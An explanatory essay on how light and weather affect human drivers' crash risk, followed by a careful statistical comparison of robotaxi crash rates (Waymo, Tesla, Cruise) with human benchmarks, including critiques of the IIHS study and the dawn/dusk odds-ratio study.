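A factor can be present in a crash without causing it. Blincoe and colleagues found that 14,219 people died in 2019 in crashes where someone involved had been drinking, but they attribute only 11,921 of those deaths to the alcohol. Their example is a driver with a little alcohol in her blood who is waiting at a red light when a texting driver hits her. Distraction is even harder to count, because few people admit it to a police officer. NHTSA's records link it to 3,208 deaths in 2024, or 8.2 per cent of that year's traffic deaths. After correcting for distraction missing from police reports, Blincoe and colleagues estimated 10,546 deaths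 for 2019, or 29 per cent.

### Darkness without the drink

More Americans die on the road at night than by day, even though they drive much less at night. NHTSA counted 20,971 deaths between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. in 2024 and 18,017 in the other 12 hours. If people drive about a quarter of their miles in the night hours, which is a common rough estimate, the death rate per mile is about 3.5 times as high at night as by day.

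Much of that has causes other than poor visibility. People drink more in the evening and are more tired. Of the car occupants who died at night, 56 per cent weren't wearing a seat belt, compared with 41 per cent of those who died by day. NHTSA attributes 644 deaths in 2024 to drowsy drivers, which is probably a large undercount because the police have no test for tiredness like the breath test for alcohol.

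Sullivan and Flannagan (2002), in *The role of ambient light level in fatal crashes*, isolated the effect of light by comparing fatal crashes on either side of the clock changes from 1987 to 1997. When the clocks change, an hour such as six in the evening goes from light to dark, or the reverse, within a few days. The people on the road at that hour are mostly the same, making the same journeys and no more likely to be drunk than the week before.

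Pedestrians' risk of a fatal crash was up to seven times as high in the dark. Light made little difference to the risk of a single car running off a dark, winding road. Such crashes are more common at night, but apparently because of who is driving then and what condition they are in.

A theory from the 1970s fits this pattern. The psychologists Herschel Leibowitz and Alfred Owens proposed that people use one kind of vision to guide their movement and another to recognise objects, and that darkness mainly harms the second. A driver at night can still follow the road edge and markings easily, so she feels that she sees well and doesn't slow down. She doesn't notice that she has become worse at recognising objects until a person in dark clothes steps out. At 90 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier examples, a car needs about 82 metres to stop, but dipped headlights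 may reveal a dark coat at 50 metres or less.

By the ratio measure, darkness greatly impairs one part of people's driving and hardly affects another. Drivers have trouble with pedestrians in the dark partly because less information is available, rather than because of brittleness, but they could compensate by slowing down and usually don't.

### Bright sun, rain and fog

*Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight* (Redelmeier and Raza, 2017) linked bright sunlight to a higher risk of life-threatening crashes. The study used 20 years of records from Canada's largest trauma hospital, covering 11,539 patients from 11,095 crashes. It compared the weather at the time of each crash, as recorded at the nearest airport, with the weather at the same place and hour one week earlier and one week later. This controls for differences between roads, seasons, weekdays and hours.

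In daytime, the sun was shining brightly at 2,487 of the crashes, and on average at 2,259 of the matching times a week before or after. That is 10 per cent more, but the difference in risk is larger, because the crashes in other weather were fewer than expected. With roughly 7,060 daytime crashes in all, the sum is

(2,487 / 2,259) ÷ (4,573 / 4,801) ≈ 1.16

The risk of a life-threatening crash was about 16 per cent higher in bright sun, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 24 per cent. A clear sky at night made no significant difference. Cloud was associated with lower risk, and rain and snow with higher risk.

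Redelmeier and Raza suspect that an illusion of speed explains the increase. They argue that because clear, high-contrast objects look closer than hazy ones, the car can seem to move more slowly, so the driver speeds up without meaning to. They had no measurements of speed, so the illusion remains a hypothesis. Glare from a low sun can't be the main reason, because the increase lasted through the morning and afternoon and was greatest in the early afternoon.

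A simpler explanation may be that more people go out when the sun shines. The matched design compares the same hour on different days but doesn't count the traffic, and the largest increases were among pedestrians and in a group of miscellaneous incidents. Redelmeier and Raza reply that the effect wasn't confined to weekends or the summer, when people have more choice about travelling. That makes extra traffic less likely to explain the whole 16 per cent, but some of it may still come from more people being on the roads rather than from worse driving.

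Stevens, Schreck and colleagues (2019) used much the same design for rain and snow in *Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes*. They matched 125,012 fatal crashes in the United States with weather radar, which shows whether it was raining at the crash site rather than only at the nearest airport. A fatal crash was about 34 per cent more likely while rain or snow was falling. Some people put off trips in heavy rain, so traffic should push this result the other way, and the increase per mile may be larger. The study can't separate the effect of reduced visibility from that of reduced grip, because rain usually affects both.

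A driving simulator can add fog while keeping the road dry, so that only the view changes. *Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) used this method. Real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones, but earlier laboratory experiments had reduced the contrast of everything equally. Those experiments had suggested that people underestimate speed when contrast is low, which would add to the danger of driving in fog.

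Pretto and colleagues asked people to drive at a given speed without a speedometer. They averaged about 85 km/h in clear air, about 71 km/h in dense, realistic fog, and about 101 km/h in reversed fog, which made distant objects clearer than near ones. In realistic fog, drivers see mostly the fast-moving road surface near them, so the car seems to go faster than it is. The sunlight illusion that Redelmeier and Raza propose would make the car seem slower than it is, since a bright day makes distant objects especially clear.

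The simulator drivers slowed down without deciding to, but not necessarily by enough. When visibility is 50 metres, 71 km/h is still above the safe limit of about 65 km/h.

### The first snow of the winter

Most drivers are used to bad light and bad weather, so a closer human equivalent to distribution shift is a condition they have encountered rarely or not for a long time. The first snow of winter is an example, and it affects whole regions at once.

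*Effects of Snowfalls on Motor Vehicle Collisions, Injuries, and Fatalities* (Eisenberg and Warner, 2005) compared crash counts with daily weather across the 48 contiguous states. The data on fatal crashes cover 1975 to 2000, while the data on less serious crashes cover fewer states and years. Snowy days had 45 per cent more property-damage-only crashes and 23 per cent more injury crashes than dry days, but 7 per cent fewer fatal crashes, because people crash at lower speeds in snow.

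The first snowy day of the season had 14 per cent more fatal crashes than other snowy days. This offsets the 7 per cent reduction on snowy days and makes the first one slightly deadlier than a dry day (0.93 × 1.14 ≈ 1.06). Among elderly drivers, the difference between the first and later snowy days was 34 per cent. Frailty alone can't explain that, because elderly drivers are just as frail later in the season.

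People seem to need a day or two of practice each year, even after driving through dozens of winters. If so, long experience doesn't fully protect drivers from a change of conditions, and recent experience matters a good deal. But other factors could help explain the result. On the first snowy day, many cars still have summer tyres, gritting lorries may be slow to come out, and some people who will stay at home for the next snowfall may still be driving. Loss of grip also probably matters more than the look of a white road, so the result doesn't show how people respond to a change in appearance alone.

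### New drivers and the other side of the road

Nearly every situation on the road is unfamiliar to a new driver in some way. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) followed novices in the Canadian province of Nova Scotia and found that they crashed most in the first month after being licensed to drive alone, and that their crash rate fell fastest over the first six months. People mature little in six months, so most of that early improvement must come from practice. This supports the view that years of seeing the world don't replace driving practice, though they may help people learn much faster from it.

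Youth also adds risks that don't come from unfamiliar conditions. In 2024, 4,703 fatal crashes, about 13 per cent of the total, involved a driver aged 15 to 20, and some of those drivers had been speeding or drinking.

Drivers can also make mistakes when they can see well but have to drive on the other side of the road. A British visitor to France who knows the rule may still look the wrong way at a junction or drift to the left when leaving an empty car park, because those habits were correct in Britain. Visitors' crash rates per mile are hard to establish because nobody records how far they drive. It is also hard to tell how many of their crashes result from switching sides, since the drivers may have been lost or tired from a flight.

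On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in one morning. Crashes did not soar, as they should have if unfamiliarity alone decided the outcome. The first Monday had 125 reported crashes, slightly fewer than a normal Monday at the time, and none was fatal. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, then rose to 1,262 in 1968.

Crashes fell after Sweden switched sides of the road because the government had lowered speed limits and run a huge publicity campaign, and drivers expected each other to make mistakes. Their driving skill had not suddenly improved. As the new side became familiar, people relaxed and the crash rate largely returned to its old level. The switch is weak evidence of how a lone tourist would fare, because he gets no special speed limit and other drivers don't know that he is new.

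### Slowing down and staying at home

Sweden's experience is an extreme form of something that drivers do all the time. They can't make fog thinner or their eyes better, but they can change the task until they can manage it. The number of crashes on a given day is

crashes = miles driven × crashes per mile

and people can reduce both. Going more slowly lowers the crashes per mile. It also makes the remaining ones less severe, because the energy in a collision grows with the square of speed. At 71 km/h a car carries about 30 per cent less energy than at 85. Staying at home lowers the miles. Many older people give up night driving long before they give up driving.

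A count of crashes per day can therefore make people look better at driving in snow than they are. If traffic fell by 20 per cent on a snowy day (an invented figure), Eisenberg and Warner's 7 per cent drop in fatal crashes would be a rise of about 16 per cent per mile (0.93 / 0.8), and the 45 per cent rise in damage-only crashes would become 81 per cent. The per-mile figures are closer to a measure of how well people drive in snow, though they still include the benefit of slowing down, whereas the per-day figures also include the benefit of choosing not to drive.

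The people who do drive in snow are not a random sample either. Some have no choice, and others are confident in snow and may be better at driving in it. A fair test of human perception would compare the same drivers on the same road at the same speed with and without snow, which is only safe in a simulator.

Drivers also have to compensate enough for the conditions. NHTSA counts a crash as speeding-related if a driver was racing, exceeding the speed limit, or going too fast for the conditions, even below the limit. Such crashes accounted for 29 per cent of traffic deaths in 2024. Drivers also have to notice the danger before they can compensate for it. Snow is obvious, but drivers at night often don't realise what they are failing to see. Most people feel safer than usual in bright sun, and Redelmeier and Raza point out that official advice to learner drivers warns about bad weather but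 not about sunny weather.

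## Do automated cars crash less often than human drivers?

On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, though the size of the difference depends on the human benchmark. The answer is much less certain for other companies, most of which don't publish how far their cars drive without a person at the wheel.

### Building the benchmark

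National crash rates are a poor benchmark for robotaxis. They include motorways and empty country roads, and they leave out many minor bumps that robotaxi companies have to report. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

Waymo builds its benchmark in five steps:

1. It picks outcomes that both sides record in much the same way: any injury, an opened airbag, and a serious injury or death.
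2. It takes police-recorded crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
3. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi fleet's record has the second form. For the whole United States in 2022, the two rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the wrong one would make a fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.
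4. It adds injury crashes that never reached the police. With Blincoe and colleagues' estimate that 32 per cent are missing, this means dividing the recorded rate by 0.68.
5. It weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. For a fleet that drives 70 per cent of its miles in the centre, the benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

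Adjusting the human crash rate for where the automated cars drive can matter a good deal. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes an automated fleet in San Francisco that moved into busier districts when it became a commercial service. The human crash rate in the places where it then drove was over 30 per cent above the county average.

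Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If a Waymo brakes oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, that crash isn't in the comparison with human drivers. Police records also leave out untouched vehicles, so both groups are counted the same way, but the comparison could miss some harm if automated cars cause such crashes more often than people do.

### From two rates to a percentage

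By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles. The table gives vehicles in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

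For injuries, the percentage comes from

1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 0.82

Over 271.3 million miles, these rates amount to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for the benchmark. If crashes happen independently, a count of 182 has a standard error of about √182, or 13.5, so the 95 per cent range is roughly 156 to 208 crashes. That range is between 80 and 85 per cent below the benchmark figure, which chance hardly affects because it is based on billions of miles.

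That range doesn't cover errors in the benchmark. The under-reporting correction is the easiest part to doubt, because it is a national estimate and Waymo accepts that the true figure may differ between cities. Without the correction, the benchmark falls to 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 and the reduction falls to 74 per cent. The airbag figures have no such correction and still show a reduction of 82 per cent.

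### The insurers' study

In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed the reporting problem by removing automated-car crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, instead of adding missing human crashes. They merged duplicates among 1,692 reports filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without a real crash.

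For the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They always counted an opened airbag as a yes, but counted a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene as a no. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't.

Only 22 per cent of the crashes passed, including those marked "maybe". According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of them involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years, which implies that people would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be from about 59 to 75 per cent. For injury crashes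 the reduction was 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The two sets of results differ more when broken down by city. Waymo's figures below are for injury crashes through June 2026, and the IIHS figures are for police-reportable crashes through 2024.

| City | Waymo's rate | Waymo's benchmark | Difference | IIHS difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
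| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied |

The Austin result means little, because Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. Part of the gap may come from counting different kinds of crash, and part from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, which extends well beyond the dense city where Waymo's cars mostly drove, so their comparison probably made Waymo look worse there than it should have. But Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is 2.7 times its Los Angeles one. With the Los Angeles benchmark, the San Francisco reduction would be 73 per cent instead of 90.

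The IIHS study's judgements and its data on human drivers are independent of Waymo, but its crash reports and mileage come from the company. Companies have to file crash reports by law, and NHTSA can investigate gaps, but no national rule requires companies to disclose mileage.

Companies also write the accounts that outside researchers have to rely on. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify whether each crash was serious enough to report, based on these accounts. In 46 per cent of the crashes where a separate field listed a police force, the account didn't mention the police and the model classified the crash as not reportable. Teoh and colleagues may have missed some crashes in the same way, but they would have had to miss about 136 driverless Waymo crashes for the true rate to match the human one.

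Jang's own analysis does not require mileage data. For each kind of car, it takes rear-end crashes above a certain severity and divides the number in which that kind of car hit the one in front by the number in which it was hit from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1, and for driverless cars it was 0.12, with a 95 per cent range of 0.05 to 0.23. Scanlon and colleagues argue that methods of this type are likely to be poorly suited to automated cars, because such cars may also change how often others hit them.

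The IIHS results agree with Jang's. Per mile, driverless Waymos ran into the car in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into them 40 per cent less often. Relative to human drivers, the ratio of the first crash rate to the second is 0.09 / 0.60 = 0.15, well within Jang's range. Both analyses use the same crash reports, so their agreement supports the methods more than the data.

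### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo doesn't claim a lower death rate and says it hasn't driven far enough to show one. At the 2024 national rate, there would be about 3.2 deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would still have about a 17 per cent chance of one death or none over that distance. The national rate is only a rough guide, since it includes fast roads that these cars weren't using. The IIHS data contain no fatal crashes, but the national rate predicts only 0.6 deaths in 50 million miles.

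The best available substitute is the count of crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes, against roughly 58 for the benchmark. Because there were so few crashes, the estimated range for the reduction is 85 to 99 per cent, but even 85 per cent is a large improvement. Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it can't get the report in time, so the true count could be slightly higher.

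A drop that large makes a lower death rate likely, but it would not reveal a rare failure that kills someone once in several hundred million miles. Waymo also cites its simulated reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the company's simulator represents the road.

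### Other companies' cars

Waymo's results don't carry over to other automated cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human Uber drivers there. The Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo had 14.1, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 after it began full service. Waymo's figure came from only about 14 crashes, so it doesn't show that Waymo crashed less often than the Uber drivers, and the companies were reporting very minor contacts. But Waymo and Cruise followed the same reporting rules, so those rules are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

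By Electrek's estimate, Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles by January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) describes this as nearly four times the human rate, but that multiple is doubtful. At the 2024 national rate of one crash per 251,000 miles, including unreported ones, and 1.8 vehicles per crash, a human-driven car is in a crash about every 140,000 miles, which would make Tesla's rate about two and a half times as high. City streets have more crashes per mile than the national average, so comparing Tesla with human drivers there would reduce the multiple further.

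These Teslas carried safety monitors, who TechSpot reports had a switch to override the car, so they may have prevented some crashes. TechSpot also reports that Tesla heavily redacts its crash accounts. Without the redacted details, outsiders can't sort the crashes by severity as the IIHS did for Waymo. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists what is known about the first nine crashes, which include a collision with a cyclist, an animal hit at 27 mph and a bump while reversing at 6 mph.

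By mid-2026, Tesla had reported 18 crashes in all and Waymo about 697. Electrek attributes the difference to how little Tesla's robotaxis drive.

Tesla also publishes a safety comparison for Full Self-Driving. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that it compares fairly new Teslas with the average American car, which is much older. His office also objected that Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before, while NHTSA uses a 30-second window. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, argues more generally that comparing manufacturers' crash rates with other data is meaningful only if both define crashes and mileage the same way.

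### The dawn and dusk result

None of these comparisons separates crashes by light. The best-known study that does is *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). It reported that at dawn or dusk the odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high for automated cars as for human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79). Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that the cars' sensors adapt poorly to changing light and that long shadows and reflections interfere with them. If so, this would be a real-world case of brittleness.

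Abdel-Aty and Ding's sample of 2,100 automated vehicles includes 1,099 designed to drive themselves and 1,001 with driver assistance. Their dawn and dusk result comes only from 548 California crashes involving the self-driving kind. They matched each of these crashes with five human-driver crashes that had the same road type, day of the week and time of day, and that happened at the same place or a similar one within five miles. They then used a statistical model to look for features that distinguish the automated crashes from the human ones.

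So the study compares crashes with other crashes and contains no miles driven at dusk. An invented example shows what follows from that. Over the same distance, suppose people have 95 crashes in other light and five at dusk, while automated cars have ten and two. The odds ratio is

(2 / 10) / (5 / 95) = 3.8

But the automated cars had 60 per cent fewer crashes at dusk than human drivers. A high ratio can mean that the cars are worse than people at dusk, or that they are better by a smaller margin than at other times. A smaller margin would still be a sign of brittleness, but it would not mean that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

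The number of cases is also very small. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement, 14 of the 548 automated crashes (2.55 per cent) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89 per cent of all the human crashes they collected. The odds ratio before matching is therefore about 0.5, meaning that automated crashes were less concentrated at dawn and dusk than human ones. The matching and the model raised it to about 5.

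That is suspicious here, although it can happen for good reasons. Taken alone, a ratio of 5.25 would mean that only about 0.5 per cent of the matched human crashes happened at dawn or dusk. Human crashes from the same time of day should have had a dawn-or-dusk share close to that of the automated crashes. The model also adjusts for ten other features, including how badly people were hurt, and these adjustments may explain part of the discrepancy. With 14 cases, small differences in how the two kinds of crash form record the light could change the ratio a great deal.

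Another problem is that a person was driving some of the cars counted as automated. In the wider data on cars built to drive themselves, 72 per cent of those that hit a human-driven car from behind were in manual mode. Abdel-Aty and Ding describe removing crashes with an unclear road type from the matched set, but don't mention removing crashes in manual mode. Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid praised the data in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), but said the statistical approach blurs specific problems and the paper doesn't describe the systems in detail.

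The same model gives an odds ratio of 0.335 for rain, based on about 16 automated crashes. Companies may have kept their test cars off the road when it rained, so this result is not safe evidence that automated cars are robust. The dusk result is not safe evidence that they are brittle either, since that conclusion relies on the same reasoning. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* cites another study of test vehicles, by Tu and others, that found poor adaptation to low light, but that study was also based on crash records.

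### Crash rates by the hour

Later work breaks down mileage by time of day, though not by light. Waymo researchers bought detailed traffic data to estimate when people drive, and compared the results with Waymo's 127 million rider-only miles up to September 2025. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers in every period they examined, including the early hours of the morning. After they adjusted the human benchmark for place and time, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, with a range of 77 to 88 per cent.

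The human crash rate between midnight and 4 a.m. was at least twice the overall average, and up to six times the average on weekends. Drunkenness and tiredness probably cause much of the increase, so it is easier to outperform human drivers at 3 a.m. than at noon. The published summary doesn't include how much Waymo's own crash rate rises at night, which would measure its brittleness in the dark.

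A low average crash rate over a four-hour period doesn't rule out trouble at dusk. If dusk made up an eighth of the driving in that period, and Waymo's crash rate were five times as high at dusk as in the rest of it, the average would rise by only half (7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 5 = 1.5). An average that would otherwise be 80 per cent below that of human drivers would still be 70 per cent below it.

### Is the comparison too easy?

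A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI lists several common objections: robotaxis avoid country roads, mostly avoid bad weather, drive fairly slowly, and are always expensive, recent cars. The benchmark addresses the first objection by using only city streets, but it accounts less well for weather. Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snow, so neither side of the comparison includes it. However, people also drive in the storms and floods that lead Waymo to suspend service.

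The effect on the average is probably small. Suppose people do 5 per cent of their driving in weather that Waymo avoids, and crash twice as often in it. Removing that driving would lower the benchmark by about 5 per cent, and the 82 per cent reduction would become 81 per cent. The objection therefore only slightly weakens the claim that Waymo is safer where it operates, though the comparison doesn't show how the cars would perform in a blizzard.

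Newer cars crash less, but not by enough to explain Waymo's lower rate of insurance claims. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports their finding that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. These figures imply that human drivers of recent cars have roughly 14 per cent fewer damage claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall.

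Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, so some of their crashes involve no occupants who could be injured. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes Jang compared for severity, someone was injured in 28 per cent of all driverless crashes but in 44 per cent of those with people on board. If every Waymo had carried passengers, its injury rate might have been about 1.6 times as high, or 1.04 per million miles, which is still 72 per cent below the benchmark. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they open are down by a similar amount.

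The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends the comparison by saying that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that actually takes place, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is fair for judging public safety, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a comparison with her own driving. If she has half the average injury-crash rate, or about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate is still 65 per cent lower. To match Waymo, she would have to be in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the average driver, which is difficult however well she drives because other people's mistakes also cause crashes.

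Waymo's crash rate reflects the performance of its cars and their remote helpers together, so some of the skill in unfamiliar situations may be human. When a car can't interpret something, it can request more information from a person in a control centre. This exchange takes too long to help much when a child runs into the road, but a helper can clarify an odd arrangement of traffic cones for a car that has already stopped. Waymo says an independent audit found that the cars still count as autonomous, but its safety page doesn't include a figure for how often they request help.

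Because Waymo's cars use lidar and radar, the result is limited evidence about the driving models in the earlier tests, most of which relied on cameras. A Waymo that drives safely past a low sun may do so because of its lidar. These sensors don't weaken the safety comparison, since passengers care whether the car crashes, not how it detects the road.

### What an average can hide

Waymo's record is evidence against the strong claim that learned perception is brittle enough to break down at every ordinary change in light. If it were, cars that drive at all hours in several cities could hardly have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Their remaining crashes also don't seem to be mainly failures to see. Of about 182 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, in which the other driver usually runs into the Waymo, according to IIHS figures. Only 15 were collisions with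 another vehicle at an intersection, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and only two involved no other road user, compared with 72 expected.

Waymo's cars could have this same average and still drive very poorly in a rare condition. Suppose that 1 per cent of their miles are in an unusual kind of glare, and that their injury-crash rate there is ten times their rate elsewhere. For an overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the rate would have to be about 6.1 in the glare and 0.61 elsewhere. If the same glare raises the human rate by half, people would have about 5.6 injury crashes per million miles in it. The cars would then crash slightly more often than people do in the glare, much less often elsewhere, and 82 per cent less often overall.

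Waymo could probably settle cases like this one with its logs. One per cent of its mileage is 2.7 million miles, in which a rate of 6.1 injury crashes per million miles would mean about 17 crashes and a rate of 0.61 would mean fewer than two. Waymo could compare its fleet's crash rates in different light without a human benchmark if it sorted its miles by sun angle and weather. The mileage data it offers for download is sorted by place instead.
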